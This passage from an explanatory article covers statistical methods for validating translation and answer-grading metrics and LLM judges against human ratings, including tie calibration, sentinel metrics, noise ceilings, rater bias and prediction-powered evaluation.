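| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
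| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Same score for every output | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

The 2010 version, which WMT used again from 2017 to 2020, counts a metric's tie as an error whenever the raters have a preference. Breaking ties at random can therefore only help a metric. It raised MaTESe's score from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random choices contain no information about quality.

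One weakness of calibration is that it picks the threshold on the same data it uses to rank the metrics, and the best threshold can change with the data. When Deutsch and colleagues applied the threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 from one year's English–German data to another year's, accuracy changed by only about 2%. The Chinese–English thresholds did not carry over between years, probably because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues argue that fitting the threshold to the test data is still fair because every metric gets the same treatment. That is reasonable for ranking metrics, but the resulting accuracy will overestimate how well a metric does on new outputs.

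A threshold can also produce contradictory ties. If three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the output that scores 2 ties with both of the others, but those two don't tie with each other.

### Why the tie rate has to appear beside the accuracy

The last row of the 2022 table is a baseline that Deutsch and colleagues included, which gives every output the same score. It matches every human tie and gets everything else wrong, so its accuracy equals the tie rate, 0.534. The top metric, Metric-X, scores 0.605, only 15% of the way from that baseline to a perfect 1.

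A calibrated metric shouldn't score below this baseline, because a high enough threshold turns all its pairs into ties. The metric REUSE had a tau-b of −0.074, which suggests that it ordered pairs slightly worse than chance. Its calibrated accuracy was also 0.534, so calibration made it look uninformative rather than worse than chance.

The accuracy is an average of two results, weighted by how common ties are:

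accuracy = tie rate × share of human ties matched + (1 − tie rate) × share of other pairs ordered correctly

When most pairs of outputs have tied human grades, a metric can improve its accuracy by getting worse at ordering outputs. Suppose a researcher treats Omar's grades for the second batch as a metric and validates them against Ruth's on every pair of the 100 outputs.

| Scores | Accuracy | Ruth's ties matched | Other pairs ordered correctly |
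|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's grades | 0.85 | 92% | 33% |
| Omar's grades after calibration | 0.90 | 100% | 17% |
| Same score for every output | 0.89 | 100% | 0% |

Omar's grades do worse than giving every output the same score. Calibration puts them slightly ahead, but it uses a threshold of 1, which erases his distinction between right and partly right answers. Accuracy rises by five points, but the share of untied pairs ordered correctly falls by half.

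A study that reports calibrated accuracy should therefore also report the tie rate and give separate results for tied and untied pairs. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall for each. For ties, recall is the share of human ties that the metric also predicts, and precision is the share of the metric's predicted ties that are also human ties. They found that, at almost every threshold, COMET-22 was much better at predicting ties than at ordering the remaining pairs.

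Another option is to choose the threshold so that the metric ties about as many pairs as the raters do, regardless of accuracy. This prevents a metric unrelated to quality from reaching the baseline by tying every pair. If raters tie 53.4% of pairs and such a metric ties the same share at random, its accuracy is 0.534² + 0.466² / 2 = 0.39, well below the 0.534 it could get through calibration. However, a metric with coarse scores may have no threshold that gives the right number of ties.

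Thresholds are also used for long answers. Hwang and colleagues counted close scores from their LLM judge as ties because their experts could call ties too. The judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, and reruns with six models as judges agreed on between 51.5% and 57.1%. The same caution applies to these figures, because a judge that always called a tie would agree with the experts as often as they called one.

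### GPT-4 with and without the reference answer

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, used calibrated accuracy on a three-grade scale. Versions of Llama 2 and GPT-SW3, a Swedish and English model, answered 15 questions from each of 20 tasks. Three people graded the answers for correctness from 1 to 3. The standard was the majority grade, or 2 if all three disagreed.

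On average, 55.7% of pairs tied in the English tasks. The comparison included GPT-4 as a judge, with and without the reference answer, and two metrics that compare an output with the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words.

| Metric | Accuracy, all English tasks | Accuracy, long answers |
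|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The effect of the reference looks larger once the tie rate is taken into account. A metric that gave every answer the same score would get about 0.56, and GPT-4 without the reference scored only six points higher. That is 14% of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score, compared with 57% when GPT-4 had the reference.

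For long answers, even GPT-4 with the reference may have been barely useful. If those tasks had the average tie rate, its score of 0.58 would be only two points above the baseline, and the other three metrics would be below it. The actual tie rate on those tasks may have been lower, since long answers can be partly right in many ways.

These metrics can fall below the baseline because Doostmohammadi and colleagues fitted one threshold per metric instead of one per task. In one task, the raters gave every answer the lowest grade. A threshold fitted to that task alone could have tied all the answers and given any metric a perfect score.

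GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now far behind current models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer comparison, from translation. TASER, a metric built on OpenAI's o3, had a calibrated accuracy of 0.549 with a reference translation and 0.499 without one, so the reference still helped, but by 5 points instead of 19.

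The smaller gap doesn't show that newer judges no longer need a reference, because a judge of translations always has the original text, which contains everything a correct translation should express. A judge of answers has only the question, and Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o graded poorly without a good reference when it couldn't answer the question itself.

### Sentinel metrics

A metric that gives every output the same score is easy to recognise. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues designed more realistic baselines called sentinel metrics, which are trained on human scores but lack information needed to judge a translation. One receives only the original text, another only the reference and a third only the translation. If a sentinel ranks high, the test probably rewards something other than recognising a correct translation.

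*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports results for all three on WMT's 2024 English–German data. The sentinels that see only the original or only the reference give every translation of a text the same score, so their calibrated accuracy was the tie rate, 0.429. BLEU, a widely used metric that counts shared word sequences, got 0.431, and the best metric got 0.542.

The sentinel whose only input is the translation ranked sixth of 26, with a score of 0.517. It can't measure faithfulness to the original, so it presumably relies on fluency. Fluency is of some use, because clumsy translations often contain errors, but it's hard to believe that only five of the metrics measure translation quality better.

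Sentinels also reveal a problem with correlating all the scores in a dataset at once. By that measure, the sentinels that give every translation of a text the same score ranked 13th and 15th. They can predict which texts are hard to translate, and those texts tend to have low scores.

### Using the size of the difference

Accuracy with ties treats a slight preference and a large one as equally important. Dilanni and Deutsch propose a statistic called Pairwise Difference Pearson that takes the size into account. For each pair of outputs for the same question, it calculates the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores. It then correlates the two sets of differences over all questions together. Since each pair counts in both directions, the average difference is zero, and the formula simplifies to:

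PDP = Σ (human difference × metric difference) / √(Σ human difference² × Σ metric difference²)

A pair that humans grade as tied adds nothing to the numerator. If the metric scores the two texts differently, the denominator grows by the square of the difference. A small difference therefore barely lowers the result, while a large one lowers it a lot, so no threshold is needed.

On the 2024 data, the sentinel that sees only the translation fell from sixth to 16th under PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch also built artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly. These metrics' PDP scores rose mainly with how serious the raters considered the category. The rank correlation between score and seriousness was 0.74 for PDP and 0.30 for calibrated accuracy, which depended more on how often the errors occurred.

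However, PDP reverses the ranking of the two metrics on the six outputs, giving Metric 1 a score of 0.71 and Metric 2 a score of 0.83. Swapping the two best outputs lowers Metric 1's score more than expressing preferences within six tied pairs lowers Metric 2's. Which ranking is right depends on what the metric is for. Metric 2 would select the best of the six answers and Metric 1 would not, but only Metric 1 rates four of them as equally bad.

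PDP also assumes equal steps between grades, and a single extreme score can distort it, so it is better suited to 0 to 100 scores than to a three-point scale of wrong, partly right and right.

### Comparing whole systems

Average human grades over many outputs rarely tie exactly, but two systems' averages can be so close that their order is mostly luck. Plain pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric orders as the raters do, gives a metric full credit for matching that order and none for reversing it.

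Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replace right and wrong with a comparison of confidence. For each pair of systems, they randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual texts and recalculate the difference between the averages. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means strong evidence that system A is better than system B, a value near 1 means strong evidence for B, and 0.5 means no preference. They calculate one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's:

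soft pairwise accuracy = average of 1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

Suppose the raters very slightly prefer system A to system B, with a p-value of 0.45. A metric that strongly favors A, with a p-value of 0.02, gets a score of 0.57. A metric that very slightly favors B, with a p-value of 0.55, gets 0.90. Plain pairwise accuracy would give the first metric 1 and the second 0.

The plain version also creates ties between metrics. The 2022 English–German contest had 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different accuracies, with five metrics sharing one value. With the soft version, all 21 scores were different, and the number of significant differences rose from 108 to 163 out of 210 pairs of metrics.

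More significant differences don't prove that the ranking is more accurate, since nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics. But the soft version also gave more stable rankings when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems, as a less noisy statistic should. The two versions become more alike as raters grade more texts, because the p-values for any real difference move towards 0 or 1.

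### What WMT uses now

In 2025, WMT used soft pairwise accuracy to test how well metrics compare systems, and calibrated accuracy, calculated text by text, to test how well they compare individual translations. The results for LLM judges differed greatly between the two statistics. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Comparing systems | Comparing translations |
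|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 scored highest at comparing systems, but on individual translations it scored just below a sentinel metric that had no access to the original text. That sentinel beat all 12 general-purpose LLM judges on individual translations, although Lavie and colleagues describe the sentinels as ranking low throughout.

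Ties may be part of the reason. The sentinel that uses only the original gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.193 implies that raters tied only about 19% of pairs, far fewer than in earlier years. Most raters in 2025 used a 0 to 100 scale, and the organisers had them grade the texts that the systems translated most differently. LLM judges often give round scores. Calibration can turn a small difference into a tie, but it can't break a tie, so a judge that gives two translations an 85 gets the pair wrong whenever the raters scored them differently. Averaging over many texts breaks most of those ties, which would explain why the same judges compare systems well.

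It is less clear which statistics the 2026 contest used. The WMT (2026) page on score prediction lists correlation with human scores for both individual texts and whole systems, but it doesn't name a coefficient and says details will follow. The human scores again run from 0 to 100, and raters now see three translations at once, which should make it easier for them to give equal translations equal scores.

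The 2026 contest also has a new task that addresses the most common kind of tie in the 2022 data, a pair of translations without errors. According to the WMT (2026) overview, metrics label each translation as free of errors or not, and the organisers compare these labels with human ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. Like Cohen's kappa, it gives a metric no credit for always choosing the most common label.

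## How rater error limits and distorts metric validation

Metric validation treats human grades as correct. If a rater makes a mistake and a metric doesn't, the disagreement counts against the metric. Random mistakes by raters therefore limit how good any metric can look. Mistakes that raters share, or make more often with one system than with another, can make the worse of two metrics look like the better one.

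### The noise ceiling

Suppose a perfect metric gives every output its true grade T, and a researcher compares its scores with the average grade from several raters. In the true-score model, that average is T plus an error unrelated to T. The metric and the average share only T, so their covariance is the variance of T:

correlation = variance of T / √(variance of T × variance of average grade) = √(variance of T / variance of average grade)

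The fraction under the last root is the reliability of the average grade. Its square root is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation even a perfect metric could be expected to reach.

If one rater's grades have a reliability of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.89 for the average of two raters, and the ceiling on a metric's expected correlation with that average is √0.89 = 0.94. If the outputs are nearly identical and single-rater reliability falls to 0.29, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.67.

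| Raters per output | Ceiling if single-rater reliability is 0.80 | Ceiling if it is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ceiling also affects imperfect metrics. If a metric's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, then:

observed correlation = correlation with true grades × noise ceiling

An observed correlation of 0.60 therefore implies a correlation with the true grades of 0.64 if the ceiling is 0.94, but 0.90 if it is 0.67. A researcher who compares correlations from two datasets without accounting for their ceilings may choose the worse metric.

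Rater noise doesn't explain every low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's predictions of how safe places look in images with people's average ratings. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but averaging raised the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach to 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, which implies a correlation of about 0.36 with the true ratings, so most of the shortfall came from the model.

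The ceiling is an estimate, and it is imprecise when the sample is small. If two raters grade 100 outputs and their grades correlate at 0.29, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.10 to 0.46, so the ceiling could be from 0.43 to 0.79. With 1,000 outputs, the range narrows to between 0.61 and 0.72.

When the same grades are used to estimate the ceiling and to score the metric, chance errors in those grades affect both. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one for each purpose. It treats any model score above the ceiling as a warning of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance.

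### Ceilings for weighted kappa

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, extends the noise ceiling to quadratic-weighted kappa, the usual measure for programs that grade essays. Weighted kappa is approximately the correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in mean or spread:

factor = 2 × SD₁ × SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

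If a program's scores have the same mean and spread as the average human grade, the factor is 1 and the ceiling for weighted kappa is the same as for correlation. Uto calls this the theoretical ceiling. The human-like ceiling is the weighted kappa of a program that makes as much random error as one human rater:

theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of average grade)

human-like ceiling = √(single-rater reliability × reliability of average grade)

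The matching spread matters because true grades vary less than noisy ones. If the average human grade has reliability R, a program that output the exact true grades would have a weighted kappa of only 2R / (1 + R). For the near-identical outputs above, that is 0.62. To reach 0.67, the program would have to exaggerate the differences between outputs.

A perfect metric can correlate more strongly with the average of two raters' grades than the raters correlate with each other, because the metric makes no errors and the average contains less error than either rater's grades. Agreement between the raters is therefore not the ceiling on a metric's correlation with human grades, though researchers have often used it as one. The table shows the correlations to expect with two raters.

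| Single-rater reliability | The two raters with each other | A new rater with their average | A perfect metric with their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Uto tested the formulas by simulating 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two raters whose errors had a known standard deviation. The scores were whole numbers, and the target was the rounded average of the two raters' scores. The table gives the average weighted kappa over 100 repetitions.

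| Standard deviation of rater error | True scores with target | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| 0.50 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 1.00 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2.00 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3.00 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

The theoretical ceiling was at most 0.011 above the result for the true scores, even with rounding. Agreement between the two raters fell much faster as their errors grew. Uto leaves very coarse scales and highly skewed scores for future work, so the approximation may be less accurate for grades of 0, 1 and 2 that are mostly 2s.

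Uto then calculated the ceilings for two collections of real essays. ASAP covers eight topics, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored separately on six qualities, such as grammar. The table shows averages for two raters per essay, a standard program built on the language model BERT, and a stronger program for each collection.

| Weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
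| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT program | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger program | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The stronger programs passed the human-like ceiling on five of the eight ASAP topics and all six ELLIPSE qualities, but none reached the theoretical ceiling. Their results come from other papers with slightly different targets or test sets, so small differences mean little. The ELLIPSE gap is large enough to matter, because someone who took 0.501 as the limit would think the program could not improve, when a perfect one could score about 0.13 higher.

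These numbers come from essays written by people, not generated text graded against reference answers, so they don't carry over, but the formulas apply wherever their assumptions about rater error hold. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) applied them to recordings of English learners, each rated by about 80 people. For fluency, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62. With so many raters, the theoretical ceiling on correlation with the average was 0.99. Uehara's program reached 0.82, which is better than a typical rater but well below that ceiling.

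### When a judge seems to beat people

Like Huang and colleagues, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an LLM judge with a consensus of raters but compares the raters only with each other. A judge can agree with a consensus more than the raters agree with each other, yet the paper calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" on the grounds that a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

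The same mismatch can make a judge look better than human graders. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests the grading of scientific figures, reports that an AI agent was within one point of the average human grade 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper rightly warns that these are different quantities.

To compare an automated judge fairly with a person, both should be measured against the same target. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images using a reference explanation. The judge's weighted kappa with their majority grade was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two graders. Its kappa with individual graders averaged 0.56, barely above the 0.53 between graders.

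The paper also reports that the judge correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. An average of four contains slightly less noise, which accounts for about 0.02 of the difference. The results support the paper's claim that a fifth person would be no more reliable than the judge. But they also imply a noise ceiling of about 0.90, the correlation a perfect judge would reach with the four-person average, and the judge is well below it.

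*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an "upper bound" from the average agreement between one person's responses and everyone's combined responses. The paper warns that models may exceed this bound because it is only an estimate. A model that makes fewer errors than one person could exceed even a precise estimate.

The bound can also be too high, because the combined responses seem to include the person's own. If two raters each have a reliability of 0.29, either rater's grades correlate at 0.80 with an average that includes them, while a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only 0.67. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives separate figures for a typical rater compared with the others and for an ideal model.

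Even in a fair comparison, LLM judges may look as good as human raters mainly where the raters are inconsistent with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on several datasets. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, and people had 0.562. On PandaLM, where people agreed much more closely, the best judge had 0.753, and people had 0.920.

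### Results on items where raters agree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, make that argument in detail. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the people with alpha between their majority label and the model's.

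| MNLI items | Share of items | Among people | People's majority and model's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, but it falls clearly short on items where the raters were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make the model falsely appear to match the human majority.

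One simulation tested a judge that labels at random. When two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, a random answer must match one of them, so on these items the random judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Adding enough of these items can make the random judge look competitive.

The comparison on unanimous items has a similar flaw in the other direction. Selecting items on which five people agree guarantees an alpha of 1.00 among them, however careless they usually are. The items were not selected for agreement among the model's answers, and selecting those on which all 20 of its answers agreed would have given the model perfect consistency instead.

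The model disagreed with all five people on 11% of the unanimous items. Random human error is an unlikely explanation, because the five people chose the same label independently. The model's errors weren't random either, since its repeated answers had an alpha of 0.97 on these items. But these results don't show that a person would have done better.

The published percentages allow a fairer comparison between a person and the model. Suppose a researcher removes one of the five people at random and keeps the items on which the other four agree. These include all the items on which five agreed and a fifth of those on which exactly four agreed, or 58% + 5% = 63% of MNLI. The removed person matches the other four on 58 / 63 = 92% of these items. The model matched the majority on 89% of the items on which five agreed and 78% of those on which four agreed, so it matches the other four on (58 ×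 0.89 + 5 × 0.78) / 63 = 88%.

The same calculation works for SNLI, a similar dataset, and for QAGS, in which three people judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The QAGS results come from a different LLM judge.

| Dataset | Removed person matches the others | Judge matches the others |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 92% | 88% |
| SNLI | 91% | 80% |
| QAGS | 85% | 91% |

The judge is slightly worse than a person on MNLI, much worse on SNLI and better on QAGS. Yet on unanimous QAGS items, alpha was 1.00 among people and 0.84 for the judge, which looks like the same failure as on MNLI. Separating items by agreement helps find a judge's clear mistakes, but it can't show whether people make fewer of them.

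The selection has another effect for graded summaries. In the SummEval dataset, three experts graded 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for coherence with Mistral Large 2 as the judge.

| Summaries | Share | Alpha among experts | Alpha, judge and experts' median | Rank correlation, judge and experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| All three experts agree | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
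| Two agree | 66% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All three differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The judge's alpha was lowest where the experts were unanimous, but its rank correlation was highest there. The likely reason is that the experts agreed most often on extreme grades, while the judge never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5. The experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. On the unanimous summaries, the judge still ranked better ones above worse ones, but its grades were too close to the middle. A better prompt might spread out the grades without improving the judge's ability to tell summaries apart.

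Elangovan and colleagues didn't tune their prompts or present the study as a ranking of judges, and the models are now old. They recommend showing the full distribution of grades, which revealed that the judge avoided 1s and 5s.

### Bias that raters share

The noise ceiling formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose Ruth and Omar both give higher grades to outputs that use the reference's wording. As in the earlier example of a shared error, the variances are 0.6 for the correct grades, 0.1 for the shared bias and 0.1 for each rater's own errors. The formula then gives a noise ceiling of 0.97 for the average of their grades.

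| Metric | Correlation with Ruth and Omar's average | Correlation with correct grades |
|---|---|---|
| Measures correctness perfectly | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Measures correctness plus the same bias | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Has the same bias and as much random error as one rater | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The perfect metric ranks last, below even a metric that has both the raters' bias and random errors of its own. With more raters who share the bias, the biased metric in the second row would approach a correlation of 1.00, while the perfect metric would never get above 0.93.

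Uto acknowledges that when raters share a bias, the real ceiling for an ideal program may be lower than the formula suggests. In the example, the formula gives 0.97, but the real ceiling for a metric of correctness is 0.89. Two sets of grades aren't enough to detect the difference, because a shared bias looks exactly like real variation between outputs.

This problem is particularly relevant to grading against reference answers, because word-overlap metrics are designed to give higher scores to answers that share the reference's wording. If hurried raters do the same, validation will make those metrics look better than ones that can identify correct paraphrases.

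### Errors that differ between systems

Rater bias can change the order of systems if it helps one more than another. Ines's harshness doesn't change the order because she is equally harsh with every system. But suppose system A tends to reuse the reference's wording and system B tends to paraphrase. Each answers 100 questions, and Ruth and Omar both give 15 of system A's partly right answers a score of 2 because those answers sound like the reference.

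| | System A: right, partly right, wrong | System A average | System B: right, partly right, wrong | System B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 60, 20, 20 | 1.40 | 65, 20, 15 | 1.50 |
| Ruth's and Omar's grades | 75, 5, 20 | 1.55 | 65, 20, 15 | 1.50 |

System B is better, but the raters, Ruth and Omar, rank system A higher because they give the wrong grade to 15 of the 200 answers. They agree on every grade, so the estimated noise ceiling is 1.00. When metrics are compared with these grades, one that grades every answer correctly appears to rank the systems wrongly, while one that makes the same 15 errors appears to rank them perfectly.

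Studies of LLM judges show how much grading errors can vary with the system being graded. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared source code recovered from compiled software by a program with versions that a language model had tidied up. An LLM judge and a human rater both preferred the tidied code in nearly all of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Almost all of that difference came from their scores for the raw code. The study had only one human rater, who often gave a different score when grading the same code again, so it can't show whose scores were right. The disagreement didn't change the ranking because both scored the tidied code clearly higher, but an error of that size could easily reverse a close comparison.

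In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge gave outputs from GPT models an average score of 3.85 and outputs from Claude models 3.56, a gap of 0.29 points. People gave them average scores of 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12 points.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* tested whether its judge's bias varied between the eight setups it compared and found no significant difference (p = 0.95). The estimated biases spanned only 0.084 points. Differences in bias are therefore unlikely to explain large effects, but with 21 images per setup, the test could have missed differences big enough to decide a close comparison.

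### Valuing a metric by the grading it saves

A metric can also be useful without replacing human raters. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use metrics to get more precise estimates from a small sample of human grades, a method they call prediction-powered evaluation.

Suppose raters grade two systems on 100 questions and put system A ahead by 0.10. A metric puts A ahead by 0.20 on those questions but by only 0.14 on 900 others, which suggests that the graded questions happened to favour A. The method corrects the human result by some fraction λ of the difference:

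estimate = human gap + λ × (metric gap on ungraded questions − metric gap on graded questions)

With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.14 − 0.20) = 0.07. If the graded questions are a random sample, the metric's two gaps are equal on average, so a fixed λ introduces no bias even if the metric is badly biased. The best λ depends on how closely the metric's differences between the two systems follow the raters' differences from question to question:

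λ = covariance of human and metric differences / ((1 + graded / ungraded) × variance of metric differences)

share of human grading saved = ungraded / (graded + ungraded) × correlation²

Here "graded" and "ungraded" are numbers of questions, and the correlation is between the human and metric differences. When ungraded questions far outnumber graded ones, the saving is approximately the squared correlation. Gao and colleagues rank metrics by averaging that over all pairs of systems.

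The savings in their translation data were modest. The best metric would save 15.5% of the human grading for English to German, 13.5% for English to Russian, 9.3% for Chinese to English and 18.6% for English to Chinese. Ranking metrics by these savings also changed their order. For English to German, COMET-20 was first of 31 metrics by soft pairwise accuracy but tenth by the grading it would save.

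Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the human result about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When GEMBA's scores were used only to adjust human grades, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human grades alone. The standard significance test was still unreliable on very small samples. In simulations with 20 graded questions, it found a difference between equal systems up to 12.3% of the time instead of 5%, while a test based on random reshuffling stayed near 5%.

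Rater noise also limits how much grading a metric can save. The noise ceiling for the metric's correlation with differences in human scores is the square root of those differences' reliability. The saving is the square of the correlation, so it can be no larger than the reliability. For two similar systems whose score differences have a reliability of 0.29, even a perfect metric would save only 29% of the grading, because it can't predict the raters' random errors.

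The method is unbiased only as an estimate of the average grade the raters would give. Gao and colleagues tested it against the full set of human scores, treated those scores as the truth, and did not model disagreement between raters. If one person grades everything, the interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of rater. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also uses a human-graded sample to correct an LLM judge, so mistakes in that sample would affect the correction.

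If Ruth and Omar graded a sample of the answers from systems A and B above, prediction-powered evaluation would estimate their 0.05-point preference for system A more precisely, even if the metric graded every answer correctly and ranked system B higher.

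## How to check raters before validating a metric

Ruth and Omar's mistakes put system A ahead of system B without lowering their agreement. Checks on raters can catch some errors of this kind, and they take the least work if done before anyone compares the grades with a metric's scores. The checks below are in the order a researcher should do them. If any check gives a bad result, the researcher should stop the study until they have fixed the instructions, the raters or the sample.

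*Judge's Verdict*, an NVIDIA study of 54 LLM judges, uses parts of this procedure. Three raters with relevant expertise graded 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Pilot the scale

In a pilot, raters separately grade a few dozen outputs and then explain their grades wherever they differ. A pilot that included the answer about ice would have shown that Ruth and Omar disagree about how much credit "rigid structure" deserves. If raters differ because of a gap in the instructions, the researcher should fill the gap and run another pilot with new outputs.

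The NVIDIA team trained its raters on worked examples and then ran a 350-task pilot. The team checked every grade and required 80% accuracy before the main study. That threshold is low. If the three grades are equally common and two raters each get 80% right, with random mistakes, they would agree on only 66% of answers, for a kappa of 0.49.

In the main study, the average kappa between raters was 0.80. Under the same assumptions, raters would need to be about 93% accurate to reach that level of agreement. Either they were much more accurate than the threshold required, or they made some of the same mistakes, which is quite possible because they trained on the same examples.

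If 80% of the pilot answers deserve a 1, a rater who gives every answer the top grade, like the bored Ruth, would also pass the bar. Setting a separate bar for each grade is safer.

### Inspect the grade table

After the first batch of real grading, the researcher should tabulate each rater's grades against the others', which makes unused grades easy to spot. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5, but the scoring guide described only grades 1, 3 and 5. Four LLM judges gave a 2 or a 4 in 0.8% to 3.3% of their votes, so in practice the scale had three grades.

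*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Examiners and LLM judges graded mock Thai bar exam answers from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

Comparing grades for different qualities also helps show whether raters can tell them apart. Keough's human raters tended to score sycophancy and failure to refuse alike, with a correlation of 0.71, while the main LLM judge's scores for the same responses had a correlation of 0.07. Whichever scores are more accurate, those human grades are a poor test of whether the judge can measure the two qualities separately.

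*Judge's Verdict* includes no grade table, but its coefficients suggest what one would show. If most disagreements had been small, the quadratic-weighted kappa would normally have been well above the ordinary kappa. Instead, the weighted kappa was 0.79 and the ordinary kappa was 0.80, so the disagreements were no smaller than random mismatches. In a good share of them, one rater probably gave a 0 and the other a 1. When raters disagree by that much, a study should stop until someone has read the answers, because one of the raters has probably misread something. It should also stop if raters never use one of the grades, or use it too rarely to show whether they agree on it.

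### Regrade some outputs after a delay

Having raters grade some outputs twice helps to separate passing slips from settled differences of opinion. Suppose the variance of the grades has three parts. T is the quality that all raters see, P is each rater's own stable reading of the outputs, and E is slips that change from one grading to the next. For equally noisy raters, the expected correlations are:

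same rater, two gradings = (T + P) / (T + P + E)

two different raters = T / (T + P + E)

If reliability is 0.90 when the same rater grades the texts twice and 0.70 between different raters, then raters' slips account for 10% of the variance in grades and differences in their interpretations account for 20%. More careful reading could remove only the 10%, and clearer instructions would be needed to reduce the 20%.

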